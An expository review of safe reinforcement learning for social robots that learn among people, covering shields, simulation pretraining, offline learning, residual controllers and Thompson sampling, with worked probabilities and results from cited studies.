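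The robust shield can't distinguish an action that the data show to be dangerous from one that the robot has hardly tried, so it may confine the learner to the first acceptable route the learner finds. This made the final policy less safe in one simulation where an aircraft had to avoid another. The learner had found an imperfect route, and the shield kept it there because it had tried the alternatives less.

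To avoid this problem, Brorholt and colleagues let the learner ignore the shield on one step in twenty and choose at random from all the actions, including those the shield would block. Without these exceptions, the learner missed better routes in two of the five environments. The greeter has twenty actions, one of which is the tap, so under the same rule it would tap about one visitor in 400 (1/20 × 1/20) despite the shield.

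Even with these exceptions, caution could considerably reduce the learner's performance. The results below were measured after training in a simulation where the learner collected rewards near a gravity well.

| Shield | Average reward | Chance of an unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99% |
| Calculated from the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |
| Learned during training | 8.3 | 3.9% |

The learned shield was about as safe as the one based on perfect knowledge, but the agent using it earned less than half as much reward. These results are for the final policies. The learned shield was first updated only after 1,000 training runs, so a robot learning with people would have to complete those runs with a shield based on no data.

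*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) relies more on prior knowledge. The method starts with a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to keep the robot safe. A learned model predicts how the robot will move and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Before each action, the program checks whether the backup controller could return the robot to the safe region afterwards. If it can't confirm this, the backup controller takes over.

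All ten simulated tasks ended with no violations, but there were some early in training, before the model had become accurate.

The guarantee also weakens as the number of steps grows. If the chance of failure at each step is at most one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps could be as high as 10%. The guarantee had this 10% limit in Goodall's hardest task, in which a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward. The robot never fell, but only because the shield overrode the learned policy at every step and used the backup controller to keep the robot upright.

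A learner may also come to depend on its shield. When Goodall tested learned policies without a shield, they were still unsafe at the end of training. Such a shield has to stay in place after training, as does the blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained for Atari games.

### Why "do not interrupt" is harder than "do not strike"

Striking someone is a physical event that a program can describe in terms of positions, speeds and forces, and engineers can set the limits in advance. Stopping is also usually a safe alternative, because a stationary robot can't hit anyone who keeps clear of it.

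Whether a robot is interrupting someone depends on what the people involved are doing and what they expect. A pause may mean that a visitor has finished speaking or that she is searching for a word. Two people standing together in silence may be absorbed in a painting or hoping that somebody will offer to help. Whether an interruption is welcome also depends on its purpose, and almost nobody minds if a robot interrupts to say that the building is on fire.

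A designer could replace the rule with a measurable one, such as "do not speak if anyone within three metres has spoken in the last two seconds". A program can enforce this exactly. But the greeter could still disturb a visitor who is listening to someone on the phone, and in a busy entrance hall it might never speak. The proof would cover the measurable rule, which only roughly approximates the original.

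Detecting conversations directly brings back the problem of sensing. Suppose the greeter recognises 95% of conversations, and 25 of its first 50 visitors are talking to someone. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it recognises all 25 are in conversation is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. There is therefore about a 72% chance that even a perfectly working shield would let it interrupt at least one of them.

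People's movements also have a maximum speed, but their social situation can change instantly. A visitor who is free to talk may answer her phone just as the robot begins to speak. The robot can stop mid-sentence, but it will already have interrupted her. Staying silent is not always safe either, since a lost child may need the robot to speak first.

Even with perfect sensing, the designer would have to decide whose standard of appropriate behavior to use. Ozbey and colleagues' living-room ratings suggest that people differ a good deal over which robot actions are appropriate. A shield strict enough for the most sensitive visitor would stop the greeter from approaching many people who would enjoy it.

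Language models might help by translating verbal instructions into constraints. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "do not exceed 5 N on cable", which a program can convert into a force limit. That instruction includes a number and a physical quantity, while "do not interrupt" includes neither. They report that even with physical instructions, current models make mistakes about forces, regions and tolerances in complex situations.

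A practical design could use a strict shield against physical harm and a short list of clear social prohibitions, such as never touching a visitor without being asked. The greeter would still have to learn when to speak.

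## Does prior training, in simulation or on recorded data, prevent early errors?

A rule such as "do not interrupt" is hard to write down, but a robot might learn much of it before it meets anyone. It could practise with simulated people, learn from recordings of real ones, or use a language model trained on a vast amount of text about human behaviour. Each of these gives the robot a warm start, so its first choices with real people are no longer close to random, but they repeat any errors in the simulator, the recordings or the text.

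### Practising with simulated people

In *Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a Pepper robot to join two people in conversation. They argue that a robot should learn a first policy in simulation and then refine it with real people, because people have little tolerance for random behaviour.

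The simulator contained a square room, two simulated people and a robot. The people moved according to a social force model, which represents social conventions as forces. One force pushes people apart when they get too close, while others hold the group together and keep its members facing a shared space. When the robot joined, the two people shifted to make room.

The robot's reward had five terms. Two encouraged it to follow the social forces towards the group, one penalized it for taking time, one was a bonus for arriving, and one penalized it for pushing the simulated people around. The best version that relied on a camera and the robot's own speed closed about 80% of the performance gap between a random policy and a policy that knew everyone's exact position. The mistakes it made during training affected only simulated people.

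Gao and colleagues then compared the learned policy with a robot steered directly by the social forces. Twenty students rated videos of the simulation, and twelve people each stood with an experimenter while a real Pepper approached them. Both groups rated the learned approach as significantly more polite, more sociable and less rude, but not more humanlike. Judging by the published t-values, the advantage in politeness was about 1.4 standard deviations in the videos and 0.7 with the real robot. With so few participants, that drop could be chance, or it may be easier to make an approach look polite when people watch it from above on a screen.

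The robot finished training before it met the twelve people, and it did not learn from them. Gao and colleagues left refining the policy with real people to future work.

Lathuilière, Massé and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Based Reinforcement Learning for Audio-Visual Gaze Control in Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a NAO robot to look at the people in a room. At each step it could turn its head left, right, up or down, or keep still. Its reward was the number of faces in view, and in one version it earned an extra point if a speaker was in view. Training took about 150,000 steps, which ran in 45 minutes in simulation. On the real robot, with one observation every 0.3 seconds, the same training would have taken more than twelve hours, with people walking about in front of the robot while it made roughly 63,000 random head movements.

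The simulator produced only the network's inputs, a coarse map of body joints and of the directions that speech came from, rather than full images or sound. It also left out some faces and added false sounds, as real sensors do. The policy worked on the real NAO without further training, and failed mainly when people moved quickly. A policy trained on video of real people did not transfer in early tests. In the videos, faces were nearly always near the centre, people hardly moved, and there was no noise from a robot's motors. Varied simulation was therefore better preparation than narrow real data. However, Lathuilière and colleagues did not ask anyone how it felt to be looked at by the robot.

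### Reactions that the simulator leaves out

Training in a simulator prevents only the errors its designer anticipated, so the robot can still make other errors with real people. In the approach simulator, people could object to the robot only by moving. A robot that arrived just before the punchline of a joke lost no reward if it stopped at the right distance. More training would not have helped, because the simulator did not penalize bad timing.

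Prior training can also introduce errors. The gaze robot earned reward for every face in view, and its simulated people never reacted badly to being stared at. A robot trained this way may stare at people consistently, whereas an untrained robot does so only occasionally, by chance. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, warns that a policy can score well by exploiting a simulator's inaccuracies, and may then be dangerous to people nearby. For example, if simulated visitors always stop when the greeter stands in a doorway, because nobody programmed them to squeeze past, the greeter will learn to block doorways.

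Designers can fill some of these gaps with data. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023) built *SocNavGym*, a simulator for robots that move among pedestrians. They point out that a reward based on distance misses some disturbances, since a robot can disturb two people in conversation without entering either person's space. They therefore added a network trained on people's opinions of such scenes to the reward, and a robot trained with it behaved more considerately in simulation. But the simulated pedestrians still follow fixed rules for avoiding collisions, so they don't learn to avoid a robot because of how it behaved earlier.

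The gap can be measured when a robot touches people. *GenPHRI* (2026) trained policies entirely on simulated demonstrations of bathing a person and scratching an itch, then tested them on real people. The table shows the share of target areas the robot reached.

| Task | Simulation | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 86% | 80% |
| Scratching, arm still | 92% | 79% |
| Scratching, arm moving | 92% | 63% |

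In simulation, the robot scratched equally well whether the person's arm moved or stayed still. With real people, movement cut its performance by 16 percentage points, even though the researchers had told them to move. These figures count missed targets, not injuries.

Reactions to mistakes may be particularly hard to simulate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which concerns software assistants, lists them among four ways in which simulated users can differ from real ones. Real users may respond to a mistake by getting emotional, accusing the system or changing their approach. A robot trained with simulated people who react calmly to its errors will underestimate the consequences of those errors.

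### Learning from recordings

A program can learn from recordings of people's real reactions without subjecting anyone to a robot's exploration, but it cannot test its guesses.

Suppose the museum records a human receptionist who never uses five of the greeter's twenty actions, including the tap on the shoulder. The program correctly estimates that each of the fifteen actions the receptionist does use is worth 0.5. It has no data on the other five, so its estimates for them are guesses, each equally likely to be above or below 0.5. The chance that at least one is above is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Since the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, it will almost certainly pick one that the receptionist never used.

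An online learner that overrated an action, such as tapping a visitor, would try it, see the visitor recoil and lower its estimate. An offline learner keeps the estimate until engineers install the policy. During training, the error also spreads to earlier actions. Qureshi and colleagues' handshaking robot updates an action's value using the highest value available in the next state, so overrating a tap also raises the value of walking up to someone.

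Conservative methods lower the estimates for actions that are missing from the data. In conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, the program minimises

β × [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q̄(s)] + E.

*A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the full formula. Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and Q̄(s) is the average estimate for the recorded actions. E is the usual training error, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The program averages the bracketed term over the recorded states.

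The logarithm depends mostly on the highest estimates, whether or not the recordings contain those actions. The bracket is therefore large when an unrecorded action has a high estimate. If the recordings contain waving, estimated at 0.5, but not the tap, estimated at 0.8, the bracket is about 0.85. Lowering the tap's estimate to 0.2 reduces the bracket to about 0.55, so training pushes that estimate down.

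This prevents the tap even without evidence that people dislike it. For the same reason, it rules out good actions that the receptionist never thought of. It doesn't prevent actions that people welcome from her but not from a robot, such as a pat on the arm.

### A laugh of more than three minutes

People nod, smile and laugh while someone else is talking, and researchers call these responses backchannels. In *Speech Driven Backchannel Generation using Deep Q-Network for Enhancing Engagement*, Hussain, Erzin and colleagues (2019) tried to use about ten hours of conversations between actors to teach a robot when to laugh. They treated one actor as the robot and the other as the person it was talking to, then swapped the roles to double the data.

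The program decided forty times a second whether to laugh, using 209 numbers that described the last second of the other person's speech. The reward measured engagement by counting events such as eye contact, turn-taking, nods and laughs.

The actors' longest laugh lasted 9 seconds. A policy trained with an established offline method produced laughs of up to 198 seconds, and one trained with the researchers' own method produced laughs of up to 46 seconds. Hussain and colleagues attribute the excess to the reward, which was higher on average around laughs. But people also laugh because a conversation is already going well, and a policy trained only on recordings can learn to laugh as though the laughter had caused the higher reward. The policy's input also contained nothing about its own behaviour, so its choices could not take into account how long it had been laughing.

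A conservative penalty would probably have reduced the laughter, since the actors laughed only about 1.5% of the time, but it would not have corrected the mistake about cause and effect.

The evaluation did not reveal the problem either. Hussain and colleagues estimated how engaging each policy would be by giving more weight to recorded passages that resembled what the policy would do. The policy with the 198-second laugh scored 24.3, higher than the actors' 23.2. The passages lasted at most about six seconds, less than the actors' longest laugh, so the estimate could not reflect how anyone would feel after three minutes of laughter. The researchers found the fault by separately checking the lengths of the laughs. Because the policy had learned offline, they could do this before anyone had to hear such a laugh.

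In a second study, *Batch Recurrent Q-Learning for Backchannel Generation Towards Engaging Agents* (2019), the same team gave the program a memory. The resulting policies produced laughter more often than not, and the researchers added a threshold to limit the laughter. In *Training socially engaging robots* (2022), Hussain, Erzin and colleagues trained a robot head to nod and smile and tested it with people in a storytelling game. They report encouraging feedback and engagement from participants.

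Recordings of people with robots can show how people react to a robot. In *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025) compared offline methods on such recordings because they thought online learning might make users uncomfortable. But someone has to be with the robot while it collects the data, and if the robot behaves well throughout, the recordings contain few examples of what to avoid.

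### Asking a language model

A language model can suggest a sensible action in a situation that no simulator or recording covers. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such suggestions match what people want. The researchers, who work for a robotics company, described 210 household situations to 100 people. For each situation, participants marked which of a robot's possible actions were appropriate or inappropriate and chose the one they preferred. Seven language models answered the same questions while playing 16 personalities, and the researchers treated the answers as votes.

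| How the robot chooses | Matches the person's first choice | The person had marked it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.3% | 37.3% |
| Most popular action in other situations | 15.4% | 44.7% |
| Vote of GPT-5.6 Sol's personalities | 41.0% | 11.7% |
| Vote of all seven models | 39.8% | 12.0% |

The models avoid most of the unwelcome choices. In fifty situations like these, a robot choosing at random would do something unwelcome about 19 times, and one following GPT-5.6 Sol would do so about six times. Xu and colleagues deliberately included many situations with conflicting cues, so everyday situations may be easier. But the models were given an accurate description of each situation, which a robot would have to infer from its sensors.

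People disagree so much that a robot that always took the most popular action for the situation would match only 49% of first choices, so a match of 41% is better than it looks. Each person's own choices may also be inconsistent. Of 99 participants who answered one question twice, 56 changed their first choice, although some may not have been paying attention.

A model's average judgement can therefore stand in for one person's when the aim is to avoid what most people dislike. It is a poor guide to what a particular person wants, and having the models play different personalities didn't solve this. With equal numbers of answers, people chose 4.68 different actions per situation on average, while the models' answers included between 2.06 and 3.46. The models are likely to miss the preferences of an unusual visitor. That visitor's past ratings would help, as they did in Ozbey and colleagues'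 study, but a language model has none for a stranger.

A pretrained model may also be able to identify appropriate behavior but not produce it. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, wrote code to move Pepper's joints as the robot spoke. Although the instructions included the limits of each joint, the first gestures were stiff and repetitive, mostly raised arms and open hands.

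Lee and colleagues improved a robot's gestures over five rounds. In each round, 50 new people rated videos of the robot speaking 50 phrases. The researchers used the ratings to retrain the model and added a summary of the comments to its instructions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the relevance of gestures accompanying encouragement rose from 2.00 to 2.78, while expressiveness rose by at most 0.32. Nobody was in the room with the robot, so early errors could do no more harm than waste viewers' time.

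The researchers averaged the ratings, and the gestures became more alike. After some viewers criticised the arm movements, the model almost stopped using the arms. By the last round, the retrained model used the same four or five gestures for everything unless its instructions included the earlier feedback. A robot like this rarely offends anyone, but it nods at both apologies and explanations.

### When learning resumes with real people

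The approaching, gazing and scratching robots all used fixed policies once they met people, so they made no exploratory errors but couldn't correct errors already in those policies. If the pretrained greeter keeps exploring with the ε-greedy rule at ε = 0.1, it still taps one visitor in 200. The chance of at least one tap in the first fifty visitors falls from 92% to 22%, and better prior training can't lower it further.

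A robot can instead go back to the simulator to explore. *i-Sim2Real* (2022) did this for table tennis. The researchers recorded people playing, built a rough model of how they hit the ball, and trained the robot against it in simulation. The robot then played with real people, and the researchers used those games to improve the model before resuming training in simulation. The finished robot could keep up a rally with amateurs.

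The greeter could alternate in the same way between the museum and a simulated entrance hall. But a table tennis player returns the ball many times a minute, and the researchers can see from each return where their model is wrong. A museum visitor who dislikes the robot may just leave, and the researchers can add her reaction to the model only after the robot has offended her.

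## What is gained by learning only corrections to a controller that already works?

A robot that has to explore with real people can at least stay close to behaviour that already works. In residual reinforcement learning, engineers keep a base controller, which does the task acceptably, and the program learns only a correction to its output:

action = base action + scale × learned correction.

The learned part is called the residual policy. If its output always lies between −1 and 1, the scale applied to that output is the largest change the policy can make. If the output also starts near zero, the robot at first behaves almost exactly like the base controller.

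Learning corrections suits actions that can be adjusted by small amounts. The museum greeter could correct how fast it rolls towards a visitor and how far away it stops, but it couldn't slightly adjust a choice between waving and tapping the visitor on the shoulder. Much of the work on learning such corrections around people concerns robots that drive among pedestrians, where an action is a speed and a direction.

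### How much can a small correction do?

Suppose the base controller drives at 0.8 m/s and the learned correction can change that by at most 0.1 m/s. The robot's speed then stays between 0.7 and 0.9 m/s, however bad the correction is before training. The same robot learning from scratch might stop suddenly or drive at full speed towards someone.

But the scale only limits how much the correction can change the robot's speed at each moment, and these changes can add up. If the correction changes at random five times a second, its effects mostly cancel out, and after two seconds the robot is typically about 4 centimetres from where the base controller would have taken it. If the correction pushes the same way throughout, the difference is 20 centimetres. A half-trained correction can be more dangerous than an untrained one because it is more consistent. If the base controller would have passed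 a pedestrian with 15 centimetres to spare, a 20-centimetre shift towards her is enough to hit her.

The base controller can undo some of this drift because it recalculates from the robot's actual position, but not if the correction can override its commands. If the base controller commands a stop 20 centimetres from someone and the correction adds 0.1 m/s towards them, the robot touches the person two seconds later. A shield would replace that action, but a limit on the correction doesn't depend on where people are.

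### Correcting the value instead of the action

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *SELFI*, add the learned part to the robot's estimate of how good an action is. The program trains the policy to maximise

Q = J + Q̄.

J is a score that engineers calculate from a model of the next few steps. It covers progress towards the goal, collisions and intrusions into people's personal space. Q̄ is learned, starts near zero, and covers whatever the model leaves out and everything that happens after those steps.

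Suppose J gives 5 points for passing a pedestrian on the left and 2 for waiting. At first Q̄ is too small to change which action scores higher, so the robot passes on the left. If that repeatedly leads to near-collisions, Q̄ for passing on the left might fall to −4. The total for passing is then 1, so the robot waits.

This addresses a weakness of ordinary warm starts, where engineers often pretrain a policy but begin online learning with untrained value estimates. The program then adjusts the policy to fit those estimates and quickly overwrites the pretrained behaviour. With J in the total, the estimates favour the base policy's behaviour from the start.

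The base policy came from *SACSoN* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2023), which trained a camera-guided robot to disturb pedestrians as little as possible. It predicted how a person would walk if the robot stood still, and penalized plans that would change that path. The data came from 75 hours of driving in five office environments, with more than 4,000 encounters with people. For half of the data, the robot deliberately approached people. A policy trained on that half hit pedestrians once in 15 test runs, while one trained on the other half hit them eight times. The base policy's considerate behaviour therefore depended partly on data collected while the robot was deliberately approaching people.

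In the 2024 study, the robot learned online in three parts of one building, including a café area and a busy entrance hall. Each session ended after two hours or 15 laps. Remote operators intervened less and less often, and hardly at all by the fifteenth lap. With two comparison methods, interventions rose over the first few laps before they fell. One method continued to train the base policy on J alone. The other, ordinary residual learning, added corrections to the actions of a policy trained only to reach its goal.

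After learning, Hirose and colleagues tested each method for 15 laps. The averages per lap were as follows.

| Method | Collisions with pedestrians | Interventions | Time in people's personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFI | 0.2 | 0.27 | 8.0 s |
| Base policy, trained further on J | 0.8 | 0.73 | 18.0 s |
| Ordinary residual learning | 3.2 | 2.07 | 28.7 s |

SELFI was clearly the safest of the three, but it still hit pedestrians three times in 15 laps. Hirose and colleagues judged the learning period by counting interventions. An intervention counted the same whether the robot was about to hit a person or was stuck at a glass wall, so the total gives only a rough idea of the danger to passers-by.

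The method also needed more exploration than the two-hour limit suggests. While looking for good settings, the researchers collected 50 hours of experience in the café area, with people present. They acknowledge that nobody can predict the right balance between J and Q̄ in advance, so finding it takes trial and error with real robots.

The main comparisons were with other methods that had prior training, so they don't measure the gain over learning from scratch. Prior training alone was evidently not enough in the café area, where a program that trained offline and then continued with a conventional online method still needed 6.6 interventions per lap after learning, compared with 0.6 for SELFI.

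### Blending with a path follower

SELFI starts with a base policy that already avoids people, whereas *DR-MPC* (Han, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model predictive controller that does not account for them. This controller plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first step and then plans again. It keeps the robot on a path that someone has driven once by hand.

The program learns six ways to avoid people, each with a different combination of speed and turning. It selects one and blends it with the base action:

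action = α × avoidance action + (1 − α) × path-following action.

To calculate α, the program takes a learned number between 0 and 1, adds tanh(β), and limits the result to between 0 and 1. β starts at −0.8, which makes tanh(β) about −0.66. A learned number of 0.5 therefore gives an α of 0, and the robot follows the path. Even the highest learned number, 1, gives an α of only 0.34. If the path follower proposes 1 m/s and the avoidance action is to stop, the robot slows to 0.66 m/s.

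As training raises β towards zero, α can reach 1, and the learned action can replace the base action completely. The program learns how high to set β and when to leave the path.

Starting close to the base controller keeps the robot on its path but doesn't protect a person standing on that path. Han and colleagues add a safety check for unfamiliar situations. If the program has few stored situations similar to the present one, it predicts the next two seconds, assuming that people keep walking as they are. If the proposed action would bring the robot too close to someone, the program looks for safe alternatives and picks the one closest to the base controller's action.

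The check stops applying once a situation becomes familiar, but the robot may have been in a situation many times without learning to handle it well. In simulation, near-collisions increased for a while as more situations became familiar, because the check had postponed some early errors rather than prevented them, and then fell again.

The real robot learned from 3.75 hours of driving, spread over about 15 hours because of charging, resets and pauses for training. Up to four people shared the space with it. They already knew the robot, and Han and colleagues point out that nobody stopped to stare at it or deliberately blocked its way, as members of the public might.

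In six test runs after training, the robot averaged 0.3 near-collisions with people per run. The path follower with the safety check, which is roughly how the robot began, averaged 1.0. The improvement is encouraging, but it rests on a difference of about two near-collisions versus six. The robot also got worse during training, while it explored, so the people who helped halfway through met a robot that behaved worse around them than it had at the start. Han and colleagues measured progress by near-collisions in periodic tests, which doesn't show how often the robot touched anyone during the 3.75 hours of training.

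They used only simulation to compare their method with learning from scratch. Each program had about two and a half hours of simulated experience among six pedestrians.

| Method | Successful runs | Runs ending in a near-collision with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 20% | 77% |
| Ordinary residual learning | 21% | 79% |
| DR-MPC with the safety check | 58% | 31% |

Ordinary residual learning ended up no better than learning from scratch, although it had the same path follower as DR-MPC. The path follower offered little protection because the correction could be as large as the robot's full range of speeds, so even an untrained correction could cancel the base action from the first step.

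### Learning on the robot's own computer

Han and colleagues' robot relied on a second computer for training and stopped to update after every 500 steps, or 100 seconds of driving. Bad behavior could therefore continue for well over a minute before an update corrected it. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates after every step on the robot's own computer, which also has to locate the robot and detect people.

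Most deep learning methods train on stored experiences, as Qureshi and colleagues' handshaking robot did. The incremental method learns from the latest experience and then discards it. This needs much less memory and computation, but training can become unstable. In simulation, the robot sometimes stopped earning any reward partway through training with two other incremental methods. Nagahisa and colleagues' program avoids this by rescaling its internal signals and the size of its updates.

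The base controller is a social force model, in which the goal attracts the robot and people repel it. The program adds the learned correction at full size. In one simulation with five pedestrians, the base controller alone collided in 19% of runs. With a correction learned over 100,000 runs, this fell to about 1%. When the researchers removed the base controller and trained from scratch, learning was slower, and some attempts never improved.

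To test learning on a real robot, Nagahisa and colleagues first trained it in simulation with two pedestrians who made way for it. They then put it in a real room with two pedestrians who took no notice of it. These pedestrians were virtual for the 100 learning runs, because keeping people walking around a robot for long periods is impractical. At about seven seconds each, the runs added up to around 12 minutes of movement.

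With virtual pedestrians, the collision rate fell from 44% of 50 test runs before learning to 18% afterwards. With physical people, it fell from 60% to 40% of 30 runs (18 collisions to 12), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The robot had learned to wait for people to pass instead of cutting in front of them, which made its journeys slightly longer.

A warm start can be of little help when people behave differently from the simulation. The robot had a base controller and 100,000 simulated runs behind it, yet it collided in 60% of its trials with people who didn't make way. If it had done its 100 learning runs with them, and its collision rate had fallen steadily from 60% to 40%, it would have collided about 50 times. Ordinary pedestrians would probably have avoided some of these collisions by stepping aside. Nagahisa and colleagues report results from before and after learning,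 but not the number of collisions during it. The pedestrians were virtual, so those collisions harmed no one, but their number would have shown how safe the method was likely to be.

### Steering a fixed policy

Adding a correction can spoil an action that works only if carried out fully. Suppose a robot meets someone head-on in a corridor. It can safely pass on the left or the right, but a path halfway between the two leads into the person. If the robot normally passes on the left and explores by adding random corrections, some of them will push it towards the person.

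A diffusion policy can represent both passing on the left and passing on the right. It starts with a set of random numbers, called noise, which a neural network turns into an action in several steps. One set might lead to a pass on the left and another to a pass on the right. If the network has learned only from successful passes, few sets should lead to steering down the middle.

*Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) keeps the base policy fixed and trains a second network online to choose the noise fed into it. Each noise value must lie between −3 and 3, a range that contains 99.7% of draws from a standard normal distribution. The learner therefore mostly selects among actions that the base policy could already have taken.

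The learner can still select a bad action. If one set of numbers in a thousand would make the base policy drive the robot into someone, the learner may try that set while exploring. The method makes such actions unlikely, as long as the base policy rarely produces them.

Nagahisa and colleagues built the base policy by training three policies with reinforcement learning in a simulated crowd of 30 pedestrians, then training the diffusion network to imitate those policies' successful runs. In further simulations, they compared steering with methods that correct the action directly. Ordinary residual learning caused large, though sometimes temporary, drops in the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision. Steering caused a slight early drop in the most crowded scenario and almost none in the others. Policy Decorator, a residual method that scales the correction and introduces exploration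 on a schedule, came second.

The researchers then ran steering and Policy Decorator on a real robot for 500 runs each, with five virtual pedestrians. The robot had to learn a local custom of keeping either to the left or to the right of pedestrians. If the course was 8 metres long, as in the simulations, 500 runs at the robot's top speed of 0.5 m/s would take a little over two hours. With steering, the robot's success rate stayed close to the base policy's throughout. With Policy Decorator, it dropped substantially while the robot was learning to keep left.

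These are among the most useful results in this literature because they describe performance during learning, not just at the end. But no person walked near the robot while it learned. Nagahisa and colleagues leave learning among pedestrians to future work, and note that it would make detecting people and locating the robot harder. The methods they compared against also all started from the base policy, so the study shows which way of adapting a good policy is least disruptive, but not how steering compares with learning from scratch.

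### What a correction cannot fix

A tightly limited correction can't make up for a serious failure in the base controller. Suppose the base controller doesn't detect a child standing 1.5 metres ahead and keeps driving at 0.8 m/s. If the learned part detects the child but can slow the robot by only 0.1 m/s, the robot hits the child after 2.1 seconds instead of 1.9. To stop the robot, the correction would need a limit of 0.8 m/s. If the same limit applied in both directions, the correction could also double the robot's speed. A designer could avoid this by letting the correction slow the robot by any amount but speed it up only a little.

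Some blind spots persist even when the correction is unlimited. When Hirose and colleagues trained the base policy for SELFI, they considered only the nearest moving pedestrian, and their data lacked complex scenes with groups. J may therefore favour driving between two people who are talking. Q̄ could learn to outweigh this preference only if the robot is penalised for such driving. SELFI's social reward covers only intrusions into personal space, so it has the gap that Kapoor and colleagues identified in distance-based rewards.

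The robot mostly follows the base controller at first, so a poor one also makes for poor early behaviour. However, a good one doesn't guarantee good results. In the café area, Hirose and colleagues also tried ordinary residual learning with the considerate base policy instead of the one that only headed for its goal. After training, the robot averaged 2.8 collisions with pedestrians per lap instead of 4.2, but 9.4 interventions instead of 3.0. The researchers suspect that the learned part had to predict the complicated base policy's actions before it could correct them, and that this used up the network's capacity.

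A tight limit may also rule out the best policy. In the experiment with the real robot and virtual pedestrians, Policy Decorator earned more reward than steering, even though it disrupted the robot's navigation more. Nagahisa and colleagues suggest that the robot's low top speed left the base policy with fewer distinct actions for steering to choose from. Similarly, steering is unlikely to find noise that makes the robot wait for people to pass if the base policy never does so.

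The obvious compromise is to start with little freedom and allow more later. The methods differ in how they do this.

| Method | How the learned part gains influence | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| SELFI | Q̄ grows as the robot collects rewards | J remains part of the total |
| DR-MPC | β rises, and the safety check covers fewer situations | Nothing in the blend, once β reaches zero |
| Incremental residual learning | The correction acts at full size from the start | Only the robot's own speed limits |
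| Diffusion steering | The second network learns to choose noise, but its range never widens | The actions the base policy can produce |

None of these methods requires evidence that the robot is safe with people before giving the learned part more influence. A designer could require it, for example by raising the scale from 0.1 to 0.2 m/s only after enough encounters without a near-collision. By the same calculation as for the greeter's jokes, the upper confidence limit on the near-collision rate would fall to 1% after about 367 consecutive encounters without one. The count would have to start again after each increase, because a good record with the scale at 0.1 m/s is weak evidence of how the robot will behave at 0.2 m/s.

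## How can a robot explore cautiously when it must try actions on people?

A robot can learn some things only by trying them on people. For example, visitors to one shopping mall may want a robot to speak faster than visitors to another mall would like, and an artificial knee that suits one amputee may cause another to trip. The designer can still decide which actions the robot may try, how often it may try them, and when it should ask instead of trying.

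### Choosing from an approved list

The simplest precaution is to leave harmful actions, such as the greeter's tap on the shoulder, off the robot's list of actions before learning starts. The list, unlike a shield's map, approves each action for every situation, so the robot may still tell a joke at a bad moment.

The robot should quickly stop repeating actions on the list that people dislike. Thompson sampling, a bandit method, tries each action about as often as that action is likely to be the best, given the evidence so far. The ε-greedy rule, by contrast, ignores this evidence when it explores.

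If each reward is either 1 or 0, the program keeps two numbers for each action, s for successes and f for failures. Both commonly start at 1. After a reward r, the program updates them:

s ← s + r, f ← f + (1 − r).

The two numbers define a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is. Its average is s/(s + f), and it narrows as data accumulate. To choose an action, the program draws one success rate at random from each action's distribution, then takes the action with the highest draw.

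Suppose waving has worked three times in five and the joke has failed five times in five. Waving then has s = 4 and f = 3, an average of 57%, while the joke has s = 1 and f = 6, an average of 14%. The value drawn for the joke is higher than the value drawn for waving only about 3% of the time, and each further failure of the joke makes this rarer, so Thompson sampling reduces repeated errors. Before there are any data, however, all the distributions are the same and the robot chooses at random, so Thompson sampling doesn't prevent first errors.

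### Six ways of speaking in a mall

*What you reward is what you learn* tested Thompson sampling with the public. For 12 days, a humanoid robot 28 centimetres tall gave directions and chatted beside the floor maps in a Japanese shopping mall. At the start of each encounter, the program chose slow, normal or fast speech, and concise or detailed answers. The researchers had tried all six combinations on the robot beforehand and agreed that they were natural and safe. However, a language model composed the answers, so the researchers had not approved everything the robot might say.

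The robot learned separately from three definitions of success, over more than 1,400 encounters in total:

- The visitor rated the conversation at least 6 out of 7 on a tablet.
- The conversation closed with thanks or a goodbye.
- The robot and the visitor each spoke at least twice.

Three of the researchers watched each encounter through the robot's camera and voted on it as soon as it ended, so the robot did not have to recognise a goodbye or count turns.

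For each reward, the plan was to try every style five times as a cold start, then let Thompson sampling choose the style for 450 more encounters. Missing data left the third reward with 19 cold-start trials instead of 30. The table shows the number of successes and trials, including those from the cold start.

| Style | High rating | Thanks or goodbye | Two turns each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 18 of 44 | 32 of 96 | 118 of 198 |
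| Slow, detailed | 19 of 39 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 8 |
| Normal, concise | 62 of 98 | 58 of 148 | 55 of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 146 of 240 | 38 of 105 | 9 of 18 |
| Fast, concise | 6 of 16 | 44 of 114 | 12 of 27 |
| Fast, detailed | 24 of 43 | 0 of 8 | 70 of 117 |

Each reward favoured a different way of speaking. When visitors' ratings were the reward, the robot spoke at normal speed in 70% of encounters. Rewarding conversations that ended properly favoured concise speech at normal speed, with three other styles not far behind. Rewarding longer conversations favoured slow, concise speech and fast, detailed speech. The researchers suggest that a fast, detailed answer gives visitors more to ask about, and that detailed answers make a conversation harder to end.

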